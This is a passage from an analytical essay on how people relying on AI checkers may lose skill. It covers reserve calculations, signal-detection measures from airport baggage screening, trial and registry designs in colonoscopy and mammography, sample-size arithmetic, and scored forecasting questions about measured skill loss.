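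The model also assumes that people and the checker miss errors independently, that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works, and that everyone knows when it has failed. These assumptions are mostly optimistic. If the checker fails silently, nobody starts rebuilding. If a major software change both disables the checker and introduces new errors, the checker fails when errors are most common. The model also leaves out automation bias, so its reviewers never defer to a checker that is wrong.

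Real employers may fail to foresee the loss of skill, as the accountants' managers apparently did. They might then keep even less skill than the model predicts, or keep more by accident because nobody removed the practice. Gan and Gan accept that the evidence from colonoscopy and aviation does not isolate their mechanism. The fall in the Polish colonoscopy study happened within months, while doctors still had plenty of unaided practice, so an employer's gradual decision to pay for less of it probably did not cause the fall.

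### The size of a reserve

Gan and Gan's reserve calculation needs fewer assumptions, because it does not depend on why skill declines. Suppose an organisation needs a skill of 1 to meet its standard, keeps 90% of its skill each period, and starts training only when the checker fails. If the training takes effect four periods later, existing staff must cover the decision at the moment of failure and the three decisions after it.

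If the organisation's skill starts at exactly 1, it falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.73, so the organisation misses the standard at every decision after the first. To have a skill of 1 at the fourth decision, it must start with 1/0.9³, or 1.372, which is a reserve of 37%. Its skill then falls to 1.235, 1.111 and 1.

More generally, the starting skill must be the required skill divided by q^(L−1), where q is the fraction of skill that survives each period and L is the number of periods before training counts. The starting skill needed rises quickly as q falls or L grows. If 80% survives each period instead of 90%, with L still at four, the organisation must start with 1.95 times the required skill. If training takes eight periods instead of four, with survival still at 90%, it must start with 2.09 times the required skill.

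Lowering the survival rate accounts for departures. If a period is a year and 3% of the staff also retire each year, the organisation keeps about 87% of its skill each year and must start with about 1.5.

The organisation needs less if trainees are already due to finish, if checking by hand during the failure keeps staff in practice, or if it can hire help. But Gartner, which sells research and advice to businesses, reports in *AI’s Double-Edged Sword* that senior posts in software development, recruiting and legal work often take 12 to 18 months to fill. If other employers have also stopped training beginners, there may be few people to hire.

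A skill of 1 is also a low requirement. In the model, an organisation needs a skill of 8.31 to catch 90% of errors unaided with a 5% false-alarm rate. That is more than three times the skill kept by the organisation with the intermediate checker. With the same four-period wait and 10% loss, an organisation would have to start with 11.4 to end up with 8.31.

### Published forecasts

Gartner has made most of the prominent forecasts about skill loss from AI. In October 2025, it predicted that half of the world's organisations would require "AI-free" skills assessments "through 2026" because of the atrophy of critical thinking (Gartner, 2025). The announcement gives no data for the figure. heise online's *Gartner Forecasts* traces the prediction to a Microsoft study, but evidence that AI reduces critical thinking is not enough to predict how many employers will change their tests.

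The deadline for this forecast is 31 December 2026, but there appears to be no published count of AI-free tests to score it against. Employers have changed how they hire. *AI Is Changing Hiring, but Human Skills Still Valued Most* (Marken and Malek Ash, 2026) reports that AI has changed what two in three employers want from entry-level recruits. *Employers favour skills tests over resumes amid hiring 'confidence crisis'* (Tilo, 2026) reports that employers prefer testing candidates to reading their résumés. But a skills test may allow or even require AI, and Gartner also predicts that by 2027 three-quarters of hiring processes will test how well candidates use it.

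Even an accurate count would not fully settle the forecast. Gartner predicted that employers would introduce the tests because people had lost skills, but employers might ban AI from a test simply to know whose work they are marking.

Gartner's other forecasts have later deadlines and little more support:

| Forecast | Due | Basis given |
|---|---|---|
| Half of enterprises face irreversible skill shortages in at least two critical roles | 2030 | None beyond general causes such as unchecked automation |
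| 30% of enterprises make worse decisions because they rely too much on AI | 2030 | A survey of 114 human-resources leaders about changes to job roles |
| The half-life of technical skills falls from eight years to as little as two | 2030 | None |

The prediction about worse decisions comes from Gartner's *CHROs Must Accelerate Learning and Development* (2026). More than a quarter of the leaders surveyed had already redefined jobs or skills because of new technology, but that doesn't measure how well their staff make decisions. The forecast would also be hard to check in 2030, since few companies record the quality of their decisions. Similarly, nobody could confirm by 2030 that a shortage was "irreversible".

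The half-life in Gartner's *What AI in the Workforce Actually Means for Your Organization* refers to how soon a skill stops being useful, not how soon people forget it. A programmer could still remember a language after employers had stopped using it. If the forecast is correct, reviewers would need to learn new material more often, which would shorten the competence window even if they forgot nothing.

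Researchers have tested a few narrower predictions. The US Army's method overestimated how much skill soldiers would lose in six months, but many of them had practised in the meantime. Pedersen and colleagues overestimated how much AI would help doctors. The experienced ones did not improve even while they had it.

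## How the loss of skill could be tracked and forecast

Few organisations could tell whether a forecast of lost skill had come true, because few measure the skill more than once. To measure the loss well, an organisation would test the same people without the AI, once before it is introduced and several times afterwards. If different people took each test, the retirement of a few strong reviewers could look like forgetting. The organisation would also need a comparison group that doesn't yet have the AI. The Polish colonoscopy study had no such group, so it couldn't rule out that other changes that winter affected its results.

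Unaided performance and the ability to check AI need separate scores, and the test of checking should include both correct and incorrect AI work.

### Skill and suspicion

People can catch more errors just by becoming more suspicious. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) asked 31 airport security screeners to inspect 128 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a prohibited item. The screeners inspected half of the images as usual, and for the rest they were told to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Ten screeners barely changed how often they rejected bags, so the researchers left them out. The table shows the results for the other 21.

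| Items and instruction | Prohibited items found | Harmless bags rejected | d′ | dₐ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items known from training, usual standard | 79% | 9% | 2.25 | 2.03 |
| Items known from training, stricter standard | 90% | 25% | 2.01 | 2.08 |
| New items, usual standard | 58% | 9% | 1.63 | 1.28 |
| New items, stricter standard | 71% | 25% | 1.27 | 1.19 |

Under the stricter standard, screeners found more prohibited items but also rejected nearly three times as many harmless bags. Eye tracking showed that they were no more likely to look at the prohibited item, so the instruction had changed their decisions but not how they searched.

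A measure of skill should stay the same when only suspicion changes, but d′, the score in Gan and Gan's model, fell. It assumes that the evidence varies as much among bags with a prohibited item as among harmless ones. In practice some weapons are obvious and others nearly invisible, so the evidence varies more among bags that contain one. The alternative score, dₐ, allows for this:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

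Here z is the same bell-curve conversion as in d′, and s is the spread of the evidence for harmless bags divided by the spread for the others. In the table, s is 0.6. After a second experiment with 124 screeners, Sterchi and colleagues recommended reporting dₐ, with s set to 0.5, alongside d′.

The choice of score could reverse a conclusion about AI's effect on reviewers. Suppose a reliable AI makes reviewers less suspicious, and over a year they go from the second row of the table to the first. The share of errors they find falls from 90% to 79%, which suggests they have become worse, while d′ suggests they have improved. Their dₐ has hardly changed, and telling them to be stricter might restore their old results the same day. The adenoma detection rate doesn't count false alarms, so it can't show whether the Polish doctors became worse at recognising adenomas or just less inclined to look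 twice at a doubtful spot.

### A trial with a staggered start

Gan and Gan propose a trial in which teams receive an automated checker in random order until every team has it. Researchers would test everyone before the first team starts, then retest them repeatedly with the checker switched off, using new cases each time. Teams still waiting for the checker would be the comparison group. The researchers would also record how much each person practised, trained and relied on the checker, so that they could estimate how much skill people retain from one period to the next, which the reserve calculation requires.

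Teams picked in a separate random draw would get extra training. If they kept their skill while other teams lost theirs, the likely cause of the loss would be lack of practice. If even people who practised less kept their skill, it probably fades slowly in that job.

The same tests can measure deference. Suppose reviewers have a squared d′ of 2.7 without the checker, and the checker alone has 6.3. The model adds the two values, so reviewers using the checker should reach 9. If they reach only 7, either they are deferring to the checker when it is wrong, or they and the checker are missing the same errors.

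The main weakness of the design is that the comparison group shrinks as the trial goes on. If the last team gets the checker after a year, researchers can from then on compare only teams that have used it for different lengths of time. That comparison would reveal little about how much skill people lose over five years.

### Records that already exist

Some hospitals already use AI in only some colonoscopies, which gives them a continuous record of unaided work. Whether doctors had AI depended on the date in ACCEPT, the trial that produced the Polish data, and on the room in the Japanese hospital. Both research teams used the colonoscopies without AI to look for lost skill. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* describes ACCEPT as ongoing, so its researchers may be able to extend the three-month comparison by years, though they would still need some hospitals with no AI at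 all.

National registries could supply those hospitals. One of them, Gastronet, provided the detection rates for the Norwegian trial, although every doctor in that trial used AI for part of it. Britain's National Endoscopy Database is far larger, with more than 15 million procedures uploaded by hospitals, including 2.3 million in 2025, according to the Royal College of Physicians. Researchers can apply to use it through JAG, the advisory group responsible for the database. *Initiatives to increase colonoscopy capacity* (2023) used it to compare polyp detection at weekends and on weekdays, and between regular and temporary staff. A similar study could follow the same doctors before and after their hospital bought AI, if it could establish which procedures used the AI.

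Registry figures can be manipulated. *Overall Polyp Detection Rate as a Surrogate Measure for Screening Efficacy*, a study of an American database, warns that doctors can make their screening results look better by changing the recorded reason for a colonoscopy. Counting all colonoscopies, whatever the recorded reason, prevents this.

The closest thing to a ready-made AI-off test is PERFORMS, which everyone who reads mammograms for Britain's national breast screening programme must take. It is a series of test sets, each with mammograms from 60 patients and an unusually high share of difficult cancers. A regional study found a strong correlation between PERFORMS scores and cancer detection in real screening. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2018) then compared the two measures for 533 readers nationally in *The relationship between breast screening readers’ real-life performance and their associated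 performance*.

PERFORMS could also show whether beginners are acquiring the skill. *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers* (Chen, 2016) found that 59 new readers detected 72% of the cancers in one set, compared with 86% for 726 experienced readers. If beginners who train with AI took longer to close that gap than earlier beginners did, they might not be acquiring the skill.

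Researchers have used PERFORMS to compare AI with people, but apparently not to follow people who work with AI. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* tested an AI on 600 cases from ten test sets that British readers had taken between 2012 and 2023. The organisers could therefore work out how often each reader had found the cancers that this AI missed. That would measure the reader's checking ability before AI arrived, and the organisers could compare it with later results on similar cases. Australia has a comparable platform, BREAST, which *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* used to compare 35 readers with an AI.

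Airports plant errors in everyday work. Their software adds the X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags, records whether the screener notices, and tells the screener straight away. Under European rules, screeners at many airports must retrain if they find too few, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

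Screeners are starting to work with AI that draws a box around suspected items. According to CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), manufacturers said their systems found more than 80% of the items in most categories. Bielby (2026) reports in *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints* that the airport was installing such software in January 2026, with staff still making the final decision.

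An airport could hide the AI's boxes on some of the false images and compare the results with those from before it adopted the AI. If the software added the false weapon after the AI had examined the bag, the AI would not have marked it, so the image would directly test the screener's ability to check the AI. But screeners might learn that an unmarked weapon is usually a test. No published study appears to have used records from false images to look for skill lost through AI. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) found that even the standards for testing the AI were unclear.

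Flight data would show less about checking. Airliners record when the autopilot is on and how the aircraft moves, so an airline could measure how often and how steadily its pilots fly by hand. But most of the airlines that US auditors visited for their 2016 report had not analysed autopilot use. Pilots also tend to choose when to fly by hand, perhaps on easy days, and the data don't show whether they would notice a faulty instrument. The data could still provide the record of practice that Gan and Gan's trial needs.

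### How many cases a test needs

A small study can easily miss a real change. The standard formula for comparing two percentages, p₁ and p₂, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of cases in each period. The 1.96 limits false findings of a change to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning it would detect a real change of that size four times in five.

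| Change in detection rate | Colonoscopies needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 30% to 35% | about 1,370 |
| 30% to 25% | about 1,250 |
| 30% to 27% | about 3,550 |
| 30% to 28% | about 8,080 |

Pedersen and colleagues planned their Norwegian trial to have 80% power to detect a rise from 30% to 35%. They calculated that this required 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group of doctors, which is half the number the formula gives. They later increased the total to about 5,000 and put the power at 87%. Both power figures are correct for experienced and less experienced doctors combined, but the trial's main comparisons were within each group. With 688 colonoscopies per phase, a comparison within one group would miss a real five-point rise about half the time.

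The final sample sizes were somewhat better for the experienced doctors, who performed 1,075 colonoscopies before the AI and 1,045 after its removal. By the same formula, the trial had about a 75% chance of detecting a five-point fall in their rate, but about a 34% chance of detecting a three-point fall. The less experienced doctors performed 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, so even a five-point fall in their rate would more likely than not have gone undetected. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that this phase may have been too small.

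"No significant change" is therefore weak evidence that skill survived. To show that it did, researchers should set the largest acceptable loss in advance, then show that the trial's confidence interval excludes anything larger. Ruling out a fall of more than three percentage points from 30% would take about 3,660 colonoscopies in each period, assuming 80% power and no true change. The Swedish mammography trial used this approach to show that screening with AI was not substantially worse.

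Real trials need more cases than the formula gives. Adding a comparison group of equal size doubles the number of cases needed per group in each period, and with two groups the total is four times as large. The formula also treats every colonoscopy as independent, although the Norwegian doctors changed by very different amounts. Beyond a certain point, adding doctors helps more than adding colonoscopies by the same few doctors.

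Tests with planted errors have the same problem. Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would measure a d′ of 1.645 with a standard error of 0.25, so the true value could plausibly be from about 1.15 to 2.1. That is precise enough to show that a reviewer is far below a demanding standard, but not to detect one period's loss of skill in their model. By their approximation, detecting that loss with 80% power would require averaging the scores of about 75 reviewers, or 150 in each group with a comparison group.

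*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million false threat images shown to 728 airport screeners over four years. About 100 images per screener were usually enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. That is adequate for comparing groups, but 0.9 is preferable for decisions about individuals, and reaching it took an average of 481 images in half a year. PERFORMS, with 60 cases in a set, is therefore much better suited to tracking hundreds of readers together than to detecting a small loss of skill in one of them.

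### Cheaper signs

Employers already have figures that might give some indication of a loss of skill. The table ranks five of them, from least to most likely to mislead.

| Sign | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| Number of beginners hired | Beginners may learn little if AI does their work, and the number says nothing about current reviewers |
| Hours worked without AI | People may save the easy cases for those hours |
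| Rate of disagreement with the AI | It falls when the AI improves as well as when reviewers defer or lose skill |
| Time spent on each review | A fast reviewer may be expert or careless, and a slow one may be distracted |
| Number of approvals | It can rise because reviewers have stopped reading |

Hiring and practice rank highest because they are fairly easy to count and affect later skill, though they don't measure it. Approvals rank last because people can keep approving requests after they stop paying attention, as Mitchell and colleagues describe among users of AI agents.

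The rate at which a reviewer disagrees with an AI can't show on its own whether the reviewer's checking has worsened, because the rate also falls when the AI improves. Suppose an AI makes errors in 5% of cases and a reviewer catches 80% of them, so the reviewer correctly overrules it in 4% of cases. If a new version makes errors in only 1% of cases, the same reviewer will correctly overrule it in 0.8%. The figure would also fall to 0.8% if the old AI stayed in place and the reviewer began catching only 16% of its errors. A sharp fall is therefore a good reason to test how many planted errors the reviewer catches.

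### Questions for forecasters

People can score a forecast only if they agree beforehand what would make it correct, so each question below specifies a source, a threshold and a deadline.

| Subject | Source that would settle the question | Threshold for "yes" | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | A journal article on at least 20 doctors working without AI, before it arrived and at least a year after, with 3,500 colonoscopies in each period and a comparison group that never had AI | Adenoma detection fell by at least 3 percentage points more than in the comparison group | 31 December 2029 |
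| Breast screening | A published analysis of PERFORMS scores for at least 100 readers, before their centres adopted AI and at least a year after, with readers from other centres for comparison | The share of cancers found fell by at least 3 points more than at the other centres | 31 December 2030 |
| Airport screening | A journal article on at least 100 screeners who each saw 100 false images without AI boxes, before AI arrived and again at least six months after | The share of false images found fell by at least 5 points | 31 December 2029 |
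| Programming | A paper or employer's report that tested the same 75 or more programmers twice, at least a year apart, on hidden errors in AI-written code, without AI help | The share of errors found fell by at least 10 points | 31 December 2028 |
| Supply of beginners | The National Student Clearinghouse's figures for autumn 2028 | US undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science is at least 10% below its autumn 2026 level | 31 March 2029 |

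The first four questions depend on studies that may never appear, so a "no" could mean either that skill had lasted or that nobody had measured it. Forecasters should therefore give two probabilities for each question: that a qualifying study will appear by the deadline, and that the first such study will meet the threshold. If none appears by then, only the first probability is scored.

The Brier score is a simple way to mark the answers. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 70% chance scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so a forecaster should at least beat that. Five questions are too few to tell good judgement from luck, but many forecasters could answer them, and the same questions could be set again for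 later years.

An organisation can learn faster by forecasting the results of its own next test. In the earlier example of 100 reviewers, 79 were still qualified after two years whether their loss of skill had stopped or was continuing. The forecasts for the third year are 77 if it had stopped and 71 if it was continuing, which are hard to tell apart. The fourth-year forecasts, 75 and 61, are easier to distinguish, but the organisation needs 60 qualified reviewers, so by then it has little time left to act. It would help to forecast average scores as well as the number who pass, because averages also fall when people who still pass lose skill.

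### Obstacles to honest results

People who depend most on AI may refuse to be tested without it, as METR found when it tried to recruit programmers. The results would then overstate the skill of the whole workforce. British breast screening largely avoids this problem by making the PERFORMS test compulsory. An employer that can't make testing compulsory should at least report how many people refused and how they had scored in earlier tests.

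Employers also have little reason to publish bad results. A software company would alarm its customers, and might help anyone suing it, by announcing that its reviewers missed half of the planted errors. National bodies collect the British endoscopy and screening data, so researchers don't have to rely on individual hospitals to volunteer their results. An industry body or insurer could similarly collect software companies' results in confidence and publish only averages.

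People's scores can also rise with repeated testing because they get used to the test. The airport screeners found a larger share of the false images over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether they had become more skilled or more familiar with the images. The system also gave no usable false-alarm rate, so the screeners may just have become more suspicious of every bag. In the study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners judged 34% of such images unrealistic, for example because a weapon seemed to pass through another object. Someone who learned to spot those flaws would score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

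A test can also change how willing people are to raise an alarm. *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) describes a test set meant to reduce unnecessary recalls. Among the 317 readers who took the regular sets before and after it, the recall rate fell significantly. If a centre had introduced AI in the same months, a researcher could easily have attributed the change to the AI.

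Airports guard against some of this with covert tests, in which auditors try to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the false images also did better in these tests, though they caught only 79% of the real items. Employers could similarly keep a second set of planted errors, of kinds that never appear in training, and use them rarely enough that reviewers don't learn to recognise them.
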